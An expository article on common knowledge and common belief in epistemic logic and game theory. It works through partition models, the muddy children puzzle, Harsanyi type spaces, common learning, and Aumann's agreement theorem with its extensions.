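# Common Knowledge and Mutual Modelling: How Agents Can Agree about Each Other without Agreeing on the Facts

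## Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and common belief

In philosophy, game theory and computer science, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. Researchers use both concepts, and their counterparts for belief and probability, to study how agents (people, firms or computer programs) predict one another. Agents who predict one another well may still disagree about the outside world, know almost nothing about it, or share a mistake about it. The theory can distinguish these cases because it treats each agent's beliefs as further facts, which the other agents can get right or wrong.

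The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) opens with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student knows this on arrival, and each may think she is the only one who does. Then a student says aloud that the instructor told him so. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on.

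*Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) discusses a game from the philosopher Daniel Greco that shows why the difference between mutual and common knowledge matters. Without talking, each student in a class writes down the name of a US state. If all the names match, and the state isn't the one they are in, everyone gets $10. Before handing out the paper, the professor tells the class that she grew up in Maine. Presumably everybody writes Maine. Now suppose she whispers it to each student instead, adding that she is telling nobody else. Every student knows the same fact about her as before, but Maine is no longer the obvious answer, because no student has a reason to think that the others have Maine in mind. The professor can try to fix this by whispering to each student that she has told everyone, but that only that student knows she has. Then all the students know that they all know, but no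 student has a reason to think that the others know this.

Many authors conclude that no finite number of levels has the same effect as the open announcement, but Lederman is less sure. The whispers soon become so convoluted that a student might not follow her own, or might doubt that the others followed theirs, and experimenters have found that people are close to chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. So a reader's feeling that the fifth whisper still achieves less than the announcement is weak evidence. A better argument needs a model in which one can compute who knows what.

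### States, partitions and the knowledge operator

The model starts from a list of states. Each state fully describes a situation, covering the outside facts and what each agent believes and does. Suppose a four-sided die is rolled out of sight of Ann and Bob. A referee tells Ann whether the roll is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Bob only whether it is a 4. Both know these rules. Four states are enough, because the number rolled determines what each of them is told.

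An agent's information partition divides the possible states into cells, which are groups of states the agent cannot tell apart. Ann's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and Bob's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}. This setup comes from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976), the four-page paper from which economists took most of these formal tools. In the model, Ann and Bob know each other's partitions. Aumann argues that this adds no further assumption, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information there, so anyone who has the list of states also has the partitions.

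An event is a set of states. "The roll is below 4" is the event {1, 2, 3}. An agent knows an event at a state when every state in her cell belongs to the event, and the knowledge operator collects the states at which this happens:

Kᵢ(E) = all states s such that Pᵢ(s) ⊆ E,

where Pᵢ(s) is the cell of agent i that contains s, and ⊆ means "lies inside". If E is "the roll is below 4", Ann knows E at {1, 2} and Bob knows it at {1, 2, 3}.

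By this definition, whatever an agent knows is true, because her cell always contains the actual state. She knows two things together exactly when she knows each of them. When she knows something, she knows that she knows it, and when she does not know something, she knows that too. This last property is a strong assumption about real people, who may never have thought about the matter. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that without it, the sets of states an agent considers possible need not form a partition.

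Suppose the roll is 1. Ann and Bob both know that it is below 4, so this is mutual knowledge. Ann also knows that Bob knows it. Bob does not know that Ann knows it, because from what he has heard, the roll might be 3. In that case Ann would have heard "high" and could not rule out a 4.

### Common knowledge, defined three ways

The first definition is the endless chain. K¹(E) is the set of states at which everyone knows E, K²(E) is the set of states at which everyone knows K¹(E), and so on. E is common knowledge at the states that belong to all of these sets. For the die, K¹(E) is {1, 2}. Bob's cell at a roll of 1 or 2 also contains 3, so he never knows K¹(E). K²(E) is therefore empty, and E is not common knowledge at any state.

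An endless chain looks like too much for a finite head. The philosopher David Lewis replied that the links are implications of what people know, and that nobody has to think them through one by one. Lederman's comparison is homelier. For every number *n* above zero, he believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly *n* times, and he holds these infinitely many beliefs without strain. (Philosophers still dispute whether people ever attain common knowledge in full.)

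The fixed-point definition sounds circular in the plain form that van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge (2009), in *Common Knowledge and Common Belief*, give it: a fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. To make this precise, look for a set of states X with

X = K¹(E ∩ X),

so that X consists of exactly those states at which everyone knows both E and X. The empty set always qualifies, so take the largest X that does. There is a handier version. Call an event self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it happens, like a tray of glasses crashing to the floor in a small restaurant. E is common knowledge at a state when some self-evident event happens there and E follows from it. This is probably the closest of the definitions to how people come by common knowledge in practice.

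Aumann's own definition uses the finest partition that is coarser than every agent's, called the meet. Its cell around a given state contains that state, every state that some agent cannot tell apart from it, every state that some agent cannot tell apart from one of those, and so on. E is common knowledge at the state when this cell lies inside E. Suppose the die lands on 1. Ann cannot tell 1 from 2, Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, and Ann cannot tell 3 from 4, so the cell contains every possible roll. Ann and Bob's only common knowledge is therefore the trivial fact that the die landed on some number.

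Aumann also shows why the chain and the meet are equivalent. If Ann knows E, then E contains her cell. If Ann knows that Bob knows E, then E contains every cell of Bob's that overlaps with hers. If Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows E, then E also contains every cell of Ann's that overlaps with those cells of Bob's. Each further link requires E to contain the states one step further out, so the whole chain holds exactly when E contains every state that can be reached in this way. Those states make up the meet's cell.

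The meet's cell connects to the fixed point because it is self-evident, meaning that everyone knows it whenever it happens. This holds because, at any state in the meet's cell, each agent's own cell lies entirely inside it. By the same reasoning as before, any other self-evident event that happens at the same state must also contain everything within reach, so the meet's cell is the smallest self-evident event there. If E follows from any self-evident event that happens at that state, it also follows from the meet's cell.

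All of this depends on the partitions. In looser models the definitions can differ, and the logician Jon Barwise gave examples in which the entire chain holds but the fixed point fails.

### The muddy children

The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version of the following puzzle in 1953 and remarked that it was already well known. The puzzle is usually about a group of children, but the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is about diners with barbecue sauce on their faces.

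Ada, Ben and Cleo have been playing outside, and Ada and Ben have mud on their foreheads while Cleo does not. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. All three reason perfectly, and this is common knowledge. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows the state of their own forehead, and each time those who know answer simultaneously.

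Three letters describe each state, m for muddy and c for clean, in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo. There are eight states, and the true one is mmc.

Before the father speaks, all three children already know that someone is muddy, since each of them sees at least one muddy face. But Ada sees only Ben's mud, so she considers cmc possible. At cmc, Ben would see two clean faces and would consider ccc possible. So Ada does not know that Ben knows that someone is muddy. If the father asked his question without first making the announcement, every child at each of the eight states would consider two states possible, differing only in whether that child is muddy. No child could answer at any state, so silence would rule out nothing, however many times he asked.

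The announcement openly removes ccc from everyone's list at the same time. More generally, van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a public announcement as removing from the model the states at which the announced sentence is false.

| Question | States left when he asks | Who can answer at mmc |
|---|---|---|
| First | mcc, cmc, ccm, mmc, mcm, cmm, mmm | nobody |
| Second | mmc, mcm, cmm, mmm | Ada and Ben |
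| Third | mmc | Cleo too |

At the first question, a child who saw two clean faces would know that her own was muddy. This would happen in states mcc, cmc and ccm. Nobody answers, so the children can rule out those three states.

Ada sees that Ben is muddy and Cleo is clean, so she had considered mmc and cmc possible. By the second question cmc has been ruled out, and she answers that she is muddy. Ben had been unable to choose between mmc and mcc, but mcc has also been ruled out, so he answers that he is muddy too. Cleo sees two muddy faces and still cannot choose between mmc and mmm.

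By the third question, Cleo can tell whether she is muddy. If all three children were muddy (mmm), each would have seen two muddy faces, and none could have answered the second time. Two of them did answer then, so Cleo can conclude that she is clean.

With *k* muddy children, all of them answer at the *k*th question. The proof is by induction: a muddy child sees *k* − 1 muddy faces and knows that, if she were clean, those children would have answered one question earlier. They didn't, so she must be muddy. Before the announcement, "at least one of you is muddy" is mutual knowledge only up to level *k* − 1. So for any finite level, a large enough group of muddy children already has mutual knowledge to that level, and the father's announcement still starts the reasoning. This supports the same conclusion as the whispers example without relying on intuition. It does assume that the children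 reason flawlessly and can all take this for granted, which we shouldn't expect of six real children.

Some true sentences cannot become common knowledge by being announced. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, a card player announces that she holds the white card and that the others don't know it yet. The second part is false once she has finished speaking, because the others now know she holds it.

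### Belief, which can be false

Knowledge implies truth, but belief does not. In the model, the only difference is that an agent with knowledge always counts the actual state among those she considers possible, while an agent with beliefs may leave it out. Common belief is the same endless chain as common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows".

Suppose two hikers have copies of the same old map, which shows a footbridge that a storm carried off last week. Each believes that the bridge is there. Because they discussed the route at breakfast, each also believes that the other believes it, and so on at every higher level. They are right about each other's beliefs at every level but wrong about the bridge. They have a common belief that the bridge is there, but further talk between them could not turn it into common knowledge, because a false belief is not knowledge even for one person.

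Authors use these terms loosely. Lederman warns that economists in the 1980s and 1990s almost always said "common knowledge", whether they meant common knowledge, common belief or common certainty, where certainty means probability 1. Lewis, who introduced the term, later called it unfortunate because what it names need not be knowledge, or even true.

### Probabilities and common *p*-belief

Most agents are certain of very little, so the theory also needs degrees of belief. An agent's prior is its probabilities before it takes its information into account, and its posterior is its probabilities afterwards. If the agent's cell is P, its posterior for an event A is the prior probability of "A and P" divided by the prior probability of P. This is Bayes' rule, and agents who follow it are called Bayesian. For example, Ann and Bob both have a prior of 1/4 for each number on a fair four-sided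 die. After a roll of 1, Ann hears "low" and gives 1 a posterior of 1/2, while Bob hears "not a 4" and gives it 1/3.

They have a common prior here, meaning they started from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed. Many results assume that all agents have a common prior, including Aumann's theorem that two such people must have the same posterior for an event if their posteriors for it are common knowledge.

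Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replace knowledge with probability at each level of the chain. An event is common *p*-belief when everyone gives it probability at least *p*, everyone gives probability at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on. In the die example, "the roll is below 4" was not common knowledge after a roll of 1, but we can use common *p*-belief to measure how close it came.

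When the roll is 1 or 2, both people give the event probability 1. When it is 3 or 4, Ann gives it only 1/2. So for any *p* above 1/2, "everyone believes it to degree *p*" is the event {1, 2}. At the second step, when the roll is 1 or 2, Ann gives {1, 2} probability 1, but Bob gives it 2/3 because he can't rule out a 3. If *p* is 2/3 or less, then, everyone believes {1, 2} to degree *p* whenever it happens, and every further step gives the same set. If *p* is 0.7, Bob's probability is too low, and the second step gives the empty set. So when the roll is 1 or 2, the event is common 2/3-belief, but it is not common *p*-belief for any higher *p*.

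The literature calls the set {1, 2} *p*-evident, and it plays the role here that self-evident events played for knowledge. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, prove that the chain and this fixed-point version agree even when agents can receive a continuum of different signals. At each link of the chain, however, every agent must give probability *p* to the whole conjunction that everyone believes the previous link, rather than to each agent's belief separately. This makes no difference for knowledge, because someone who knows two claims also knows their conjunction, but two claims that each have probability 0.9 may have a joint probability of only 0.8.

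Even slight noise in what people observe can prevent an event from ever being common *p*-belief. Kajii and Morris describe a case in which two people each read a number from a circular dial marked from 0 to 1, and their readings may differ by a tiny amount. The event is that both readings lie outside the stretch from 0.4 to 0.5. Without noise, this event is common *p*-belief for every *p* whenever it occurs, but with any noise it is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 1/2, even when both people read 0.9. Someone who reads a number just outside the stretch can't be confident that the other reading is outside too, and someone who reads a number a little further away can't be confident that the other person is confident. Each further level of belief about the other's belief widens the stretch of doubtful readings on each side by at least 2*p* − 1 times the size of the noise, so after enough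 levels it covers the whole dial.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A best response is a choice that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'.

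The professor's contest for $10 is a game of this kind. If everyone else writes Maine, a student can do no better than to write Maine too, so everyone writing Maine is an equilibrium. The same is true of each of the other 48 permitted names, and the payoffs don't single out any name. When the professor whispers instead of speaking up, the payoffs stay the same, so the equilibria do too, and the only difference is what the students can expect of each other.

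### Where the idea came from

David Hume argued in 1740 that people can act together only if they know what to expect from one another. The economist Thomas Schelling came close to the idea of common knowledge in 1960, when he asked how a couple who have lost each other in a department store manage to meet. The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment in a 1967 technical report, which became a journal article in 1969. Lewis's book *Convention*, also published in 1969, contained the first full philosophical analysis. Stephen Schiffer gave his own definition in 1972 under the name "mutual knowledge", a term that now refers to the weaker notion and still confuses readers of the older literature. Aumann's definition in terms of partitions followed in 1976.

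For a long time few people knew of Friedell's paper. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues remark that economists commonly believed Aumann was the first to analyse common knowledge formally, that philosophers commonly believed Lewis was, and that both groups were wrong.

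## Agreement about agents and agreement about the world

In the earlier example of Ann, Bob and the four-sided die, Ann hears "low" and Bob hears "not a 4" whether the die lands on 1 or 2. They therefore have the same beliefs in both states, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The states differ only in the number rolled, so someone who knew all of these beliefs still couldn't tell whether the roll was 1 or 2.

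A state therefore has two parts. The first is the outside facts, such as the number on the die. The second is the facts about the agents: what each believes about the outside facts, what each believes about the others' beliefs, and what each does. Agents agree about each other when each is right about what the others believe and will do. They agree about the world when they give the same answer to a question whose answer does not depend on their beliefs or actions. That shared answer may be wrong. If the definition required it to be true, we could not ask whether agents who are right about each other are also right about the outside facts.

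### Harsanyi's types

A full list of the facts about agents looks impossible to write down, because beliefs about beliefs can be nested without end. The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, discussed two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. To predict firm 2's price, firm 1 needs an expectation about firm 2's costs. But firm 2's price also depends on what firm 2 expects firm 1's costs to be, so firm 1 needs an expectation about that expectation, and so on. With ten firms, each would need nine expectations about the others' costs, 81 about the others' expectations, and more at every further step.

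Harsanyi solved this by imagining a lottery that takes place before the firms set their prices. The lottery determines each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm learns about the other's. A firm sees only its own results, which make up its type, but both firms know the probability of every combination. Each can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely the other firm's possible types are. Since every type has its own probabilities for the other firm's types, the whole chain of expectations follows from this one lottery. For most of the paper Harsanyi assumes a single lottery, which amounts to a common prior, but he later extends the theory to players whose probabilities can't be derived from one.

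In his lecture slides, Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, says that a type determines a player's "tastes and thoughts". Here we need to keep the two apart. A firm's costs do not depend on what the firms believe, so they are outside facts, even though Harsanyi puts them in the firm's type. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, use a definition that separates them. In their definition, a state consists of a state of nature, which holds the outside facts, and one type for each agent. A type is a set of probabilities for the possible combinations of outside facts and types. For the die, it looks like this:

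| Type | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Ann, "low" | 1/2 for a 1 with Bob "not a 4"; 1/2 for a 2 with Bob "not a 4" |
| Ann, "high" | 1/2 for a 3 with Bob "not a 4"; 1/2 for a 4 with Bob "4" |
| Bob, "not a 4" | 1/3 each for a 1 with Ann "low", a 2 with Ann "low", and a 3 with Ann "high" |
| Bob, "4" | 1 for a 4 with Ann "high" |

Defining types by probabilities for types is not circular, because each type is only a label with a list of probabilities attached, and we can read the chain of beliefs off the lists. If Ann has heard "high", she assigns probability 1/2 to a 4. She also assigns 1/2 to Bob being certain of a 4. At the next step, she assigns 1/2 to Bob being the type that assigns only 1/3 to her having heard "high". We can find each further step by going back to the table.

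A particular table can leave out beliefs that an agent might have had. But Heifetz and Samet prove that for any set of outside facts there is a universal type space, into which every other type space fits in exactly one way. So in principle a modeller can use the universal space, which leaves out none of those beliefs. Earlier proofs needed extra assumptions about the mathematical structure of the outside facts.

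Types as defined so far do not include actions, so the state must also include each agent's action. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, for example, each player chooses a definite action, and a player's conjecture consists of the probabilities she assigns to another player's action.

With two agents, a state is a list (s, t₁, t₂, a₁, a₂), where s holds the outside facts, t₁ and t₂ are the agents' types, and a₁ and a₂ are their actions. The agents agree about each other completely if t₁ gives probability 1 to t₂ and a₂, and t₂ gives probability 1 to t₁ and a₁. They agree on a question about the world if t₁ and t₂ give the same probability to each possible answer. Neither condition depends on s, so neither guarantees that the agents are right about it.

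If each agent is certain of the other's actual type, both types are common belief. Agent 1 is certain that agent 2 has type t₂, and anyone with type t₂ is certain that agent 1 has type t₁, so agent 1 is certain that agent 2 is certain that agent 1 has type t₁. The same reasoning applies to agent 2 and at every higher level.

### Right about each other, without the facts

Agents who agree about each other may still knowingly disagree about the world. Suppose two sisters, Rosa and Lena, inherit a landscape painting with a famous signature. Both have read the same letter from an expert, but Rosa thinks the painting is 90% likely to be genuine and Lena thinks 20%. They have argued about it for years, and each can predict what the other would say to a dealer who offered €500. Yet whether the painting is genuine or a copy, one of them gives the truth a probability of 20% or less. By Aumann's theorem,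 if the sisters are Bayesians and their probabilities are common knowledge, they must have different priors.

Agents may also be ignorant of the same fact. Two commuters stand under a departure board that has gone blank. Their train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2, and neither knows which. Each sees the other looking up at the board, and both wait on the footbridge between the platforms, as each expects the other to. They agree about each other, and also about the world, since both assign probability 1/2 to each platform. Both also know that they don't know the platform, so one of them can go and ask.

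People who share an error, like the hikers with the old map, have no such reason to ask. Two friends meet at the swimming pool every Tuesday at seven. This week the pool is closed for repairs, but neither has heard, so both turn up as usual. Each correctly predicted that the other would come, but they still can't go swimming. If the pool had been open, neither of them would have thought or done anything differently before reaching the door. In the notation above, the same types and actions occur in two states with different outside facts. The friends discover their mistake when they arrive, but some false beliefs lead people to act in ways that never produce evidence against those beliefs.

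### Facts that expectations make true

Bob's belief about the die is as much a fact about the world as the number rolled. Whether we treat a belief as a fact about agents or as an outside fact depends on which group of agents we are studying. For a pollster who keeps her opinions to herself, voters' beliefs about a new tax are outside facts because nothing she thinks will change them, while for the voters they are facts about agents. Once the pollster publishes her figures, some voters may change their minds because of them, and a model of the voters then has to include her.

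A harder case is a fact that exists because people expect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple who lose each other in a department store. Both love cappuccino, so each expects the other to go to the coffee bar, and they meet there. Their expectations bring about the meeting, but don't affect whether the bar is open that day.

A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her suppliers to accept it from her. If everyone expects others to accept banknotes, everyone accepts them, which makes the expectation correct. But these expectations don't determine whether the central bank printed a particular note. A good forgery can circulate for years among people who correctly expect the next person to accept it.

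Bank runs combine both sorts of fact. Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1,000 each. Its loans will bring in $110,000 by the end of the year, but would fetch only $80,000 if sold today. If every depositor expects the others to leave their money in the bank, she can safely do the same, and the bank pays everyone at the end of the year. If every depositor expects the others to withdraw, she hurries to withdraw too, the bank sells its loans at a loss, and the last 20 people in the queue get nothing. The depositors' expectations come true in both cases, and in both cases the bank was solvent that morning.

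Now suppose the loans will bring in only $90,000, and none of the depositors knows this. They all believe the bank is sound and expect the others to stay calm, and no run takes place. Their expectations about each other are correct even though they are wrong about the bank.

During a run, a bank has to sell its loans at a loss, so whether it is still solvent in the evening depends on what its depositors expected that morning. A workable test is to change only what the agents in the group expect and hold everything else fixed. If the answer to a question could change as a result, the question is at least partly about the agents.

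Agreement about what people will do is enough to make the answer true in some cases, but not all. If everyone in a town expects the beach to be empty on Sunday and goes there for that reason, they are all wrong about each other. The depositors' agreement about whether the bank was solvent that morning is only as good as the information behind it.

### Does private learning lead to common knowledge?

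People can also know the facts without agreeing about each other, like the students who all know that their instructor will be late while each thinks she may be the only one who knows. If such people keep receiving evidence and each privately learns the truth, does it eventually become common knowledge?

An early draft of *Common Learning* (Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson, 2006) uses a game to show why this question matters. In each period, two partners can each choose A, choose B or wait. An unknown parameter determines whether A or B is the right joint action. If both choose the right one, each gains 1. Otherwise, a partner who acts loses *c*, and a partner who waits loses nothing.

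If *c* is 9, choosing A is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 90% sure that A is right and her partner will choose it too. Suppose each partner plans to choose A as soon as she is 90% sure that it is right. Then each would do better to wait until she is 90% sure that the other is 90% sure. But if both wait for that, each would do better to wait until she is 90% sure that the other has reached that point, and so on. For them to act together on A, it must be common 0.9-belief that A is right. In general, the required probability is *c*/(*c* + 1), which approaches 1 as the penalty grows.

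*Common Learning* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2008) proves that private learning is enough for approximate common knowledge when the agents' private signals come from a finite set and, given the parameter, are independent and identically distributed over time. The signals of different agents may be correlated within a period. If each agent would learn the parameter from her own signals, then for any *p* below 1, the true parameter eventually becomes common *p*-belief with a probability as close to 1 as we like. The paper calls this process common learning.

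Two cases are easy. If the signals are public, everyone always knows everyone's posterior. If the agents' signals are independent of each other, an agent learns nothing from her own signals about what the other has seen, so she can rely on the other very probably having learned the parameter after this long. Correlated signals usually help as well, but an unusual run of them can badly mislead an agent about the other's beliefs. The proof has to show that these errors don't get worse at each level of beliefs about beliefs.

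*Common Identification and Common Learning* (Cripps, 2024) illustrates this with two agents who each see a 0 or a 1 every day. In one of the possible states, each sees a 0 half the time, and their signals match on three days out of four. Suppose agent 1 has seen a 0 on 54% of days. She expects agent 2 to have seen a 0 on three quarters of those days and one quarter of the others, or 52% of all days. She also expects agent 2, reasoning the same way, to expect that she has seen a 0 on 51% of days. Each further step brings the figure closer to 50%, the average in this state.

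Each further level of belief narrows the range of doubt in this example, whereas with Kajii and Morris's noisy dial it widened the range until it covered the whole dial. The relevant event is that the state is this one and both agents' frequencies are close to those expected in it. If each agent can learn the state from her own signals, as the 2008 theorem requires, then after enough days both agents give this event high probability whenever it happens, and both are nearly certain of the state. The state is then common *p*-belief, by Monderer and Samet's fixed-point version. (In Cripps's own example the agents cannot learn this state from their signals, and only a weaker result holds.) With other signal distributions, it can take several rounds of expectations about expectations before the figures get closer.

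The narrowing can fail if infinitely many signals are possible. Cripps and colleagues give a counterexample in which the signals are still independent over time and each agent still learns the parameter, but common learning fails. They based it on the economist Ariel Rubinstein's email game, in which computers automatically confirm each other's messages, any message may get lost, and whoever sent the last one cannot tell whether it arrived. The 2006 draft contains a related example, though its signals depend on earlier ones. Each agent sees a whole number, and the second agent's number is always equal to the first's or one higher. The second agent can never be confident that the numbers are equal, and the first can never be confident that the second's is higher. Reasoning about each other's beliefs therefore takes them down, one number at a time, to zero, and seeing a zero can lead the second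 agent to the wrong parameter.

A finite set of signals isn't enough either if signals depend on earlier ones. *Common Learning with Intertemporal Dependence* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2011) shows this with a "noisy clock". Two agents each receive a letter every day. At first both receive an *a*, which carries no information about the parameter. Then, on a random day, the *a*'s stop for one agent, with either equally likely to be first, and a day later they stop for the other. Once the *a*'s stop for an agent, it receives *b*'s and *c*'s in proportions that depend on the parameter, so both agents eventually learn it.

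But an agent who counted five *a*'s knows only that the other counted four or six. If on each day there is a 1% chance that the *a*'s stop first for her and a 1% chance that they stop first for the other agent, she assigns a probability of about 0.49 to the other having counted six. An agent who counted six would assign about 0.49 to seven, and so on up to an agent who has received only *a*'s so far and has learned nothing. This chain gets longer with each day that passes. If the two possible parameter values were equally likely at the start, the true one never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* above about 0.51, even when both agents are practically certain of it.

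This obstacle depends on the agents never finding out who received the last *a*. Cripps and colleagues also prove that, under some further conditions, common learning returns if a public signal repeatedly reveals the hidden state of the process. The positive theorem also assumes that the agents share a prior and know how likely each combination of their signals is under each value of the parameter. Two people who get their news from different places may know very little about how their sources are related.

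### When the agents cannot learn the whole state

In the 2008 theorem, each agent can learn the parameter from her own signals. In his 2024 paper, Cripps examines what becomes common when they can't. His example has four possible states, called W, X, Y and Z here, and W is the state used in the 54% calculation.

| State | How often agent 1 sees a 0 | How often agent 2 sees a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1/2 | 1/2 |
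| X | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Y | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Z | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Agent 1 cannot tell W from X however long she watches, because she sees a 0 half the time in both. Agent 2 cannot tell W from Y. So each agent can learn only which cell of her own partition contains the state. Cripps proves that the agents commonly learn the cells of the finest partition that is coarser than all of theirs. This is Aumann's meet, although Cripps calls it the join. In the example, the meet's cells are {W, X, Y} and {Z}.

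The proof again relies on expectations that get closer at each step, but now they have to do so in every state that an agent cannot rule out. If agent 1 has seen a 0 on 54% of days, this frequency is 4 percentage points from what both W and X predict for her. She expects agent 2's frequency to be 2 points from the prediction if the state is W, and about 1.3 points from it if the state is X. For this to hold in general, Cripps has to assume that any two agents can receive any combination of signals in every state, which excludes, for example, agents whose signals always match.

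Suppose the state is X. Agent 2 learns this, and agent 1 learns that the state is W or X, so both learn that it isn't Y. But agent 1 cannot rule out W, and in W agent 2 could not rule out Y. So "not Y" never becomes common knowledge, even approximately, and the most they commonly learn is that the state isn't Z. Because agent 1 doesn't know the state, she is also unsure what agent 2 believes, unlike the commuters under the blank board, who each knew exactly what the other did not know.

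In state W, agent 1 narrows the possibilities to W and X, and agent 2 narrows them to W and Y. If they shared this information, they would know that the state is W, but neither can find this out alone.

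## Aumann's agreement theorem and its assumptions

People often share their opinions without the evidence behind them, as when a colleague says only that she is 70% sure a project will fail. Aumann's theorem is about opinions that have become common knowledge in this way. If two agents have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for an event A is q₁ and agent 2's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂. In Aumann's phrase, they cannot agree to disagree. This holds even if the two have seen entirely different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

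### The proof

Suppose 10% of the pupils in every class of a school are left-handed. Then 10% of the whole school is left-handed. If the school also divides its pupils into sports teams, and every team has the same share of left-handers, that share must be 10% too, because the teams together contain the same pupils as the classes.

In the theorem, the school is the meet's cell around the actual state. Call it M. Agent 1's cells divide M up with nothing left over. Because her posterior is common knowledge, it is q₁ in each of these cells, so for every such cell C

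P(A ∩ C) = q₁ × P(C).

Adding up agent 1's cells gives P(A ∩ M) = q₁ × P(M). Agent 2's cells divide up the same M, so P(A ∩ M) = q₂ × P(M) as well. Both posteriors therefore equal the prior probability of A given M, and M contains only what is common knowledge.

Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example that fits Ann, Bob and the four-sided die. Suppose the roll is 2, and each of them estimates the probability that it is either a 1 or a 4. Ann has heard "low", so her answer is 1/2. Bob has heard "not a 4", so his is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's answer, because after a low roll he can only have heard "not a 4". Bob knows Ann's answer, because she would also say 1/2 if she had heard "high". But Bob can't rule out a 3, and if the roll were a 3, Ann would think he might have heard "4" and be certain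 that the roll was a 1 or a 4. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior, so the posteriors are not common knowledge and the theorem does not apply.

### Reaching agreement by talking

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that, if the number of states is finite, two people with a common prior who keep announcing their posteriors will end up with the same one. Liang works through a case with nine equally likely states. Ann's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and Bob's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}. The event is {3, 4}, the true state is 1, and Ann and Bob take turns announcing their posteriors.

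| Speaker | Posterior | States this rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann | 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Ann gives the same figure twice, but Bob learns something from it only the second time. If the state were 4, she would have started with {4, 5, 6}, and Bob's announcement would have left her certain of the event. Since her figure hasn't changed, Bob can rule out state 4, and his posterior falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

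With finitely many states, the announcements can rule out more states only so many times. Once nobody is learning anything, the posteriors are common knowledge and the theorem applies. (The figure they settle on may still leave out some of what they know between them.)

Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, points out that real conversations may never converge if people keep receiving new private information. He proves that, given a common prior, at no point in a conversation can a speaker tell a listener whether the listener's later estimate will be higher or lower than the speaker's current one.

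In the earlier example, when the roll is 2, Ann gives 1/2 and Bob gives 1/3. If Ann tells Bob that his estimate will stay below hers, he can infer that she heard "low", because after "high" she would expect his estimate to be the higher one. He then knows that the roll is 1 or 2, so he moves to 1/2, which makes her forecast wrong. People who argue about politics often make such forecasts about each other, and their forecasts are usually right.

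### How long it takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proves that honest, rational agents can reach approximate agreement without an impractically long conversation. He had suspected that such people disagree because the conversation, though sure to end, would be too long to finish. His agents estimate a quantity between 0 and 1. To bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Two-bit messages are enough, so for a fixed δ the conversation takes on the order of 1/ε² bits. The bound is the same however much the agents know.

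The reason is that a Bayesian who shares her estimate should expect the other person's new estimate to equal hers on average. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice gives them 90%. Once she tells him, his new estimate may be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she should expect it to average 90%. Bob's new estimate is therefore Alice's plus a deviation that averages zero, so the mean square of his estimate exceeds the mean square of hers by the mean squared gap between them.

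When Bob announces his estimate, the same holds for Alice's next one. So the mean square rises with every message by the mean squared gap, and it can never exceed 1. At least one of the first K gaps must therefore have a mean square of 1/K or less, so the chance that this gap exceeds ε is at most 1/(Kε²). With K = 1/(δε²), that chance is at most δ. For example, Alice and Bob need at most 1,000 messages to come within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.9.

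Aaronson also shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate such a conversation closely enough that nobody could tell the difference. The time this takes doesn't grow with the amount they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he concedes that the method is not yet practical. He sets aside whether the agents' estimates are good, which agreement doesn't guarantee. Two people who ignored their evidence and said 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages.

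### Approximate common knowledge

The theorem still holds approximately when common knowledge is only approximate. Monderer and Samet proved that if the agents' posteriors are common *p*-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − *p*).

The proof again uses averages. If the posteriors are common *p*-belief, some *p*-evident event X occurs, and whenever it occurs both agents give probability at least *p* to the posteriors being q₁ and q₂. Agent 1's posterior is q₁ in each of her cells that overlaps X, so q₁ is also the prior probability of A given the union of those cells. X accounts for at least a share *p* of the union's probability, so q₁ differs from the probability of A given X by at most 1 − *p*. The same is true of q₂.

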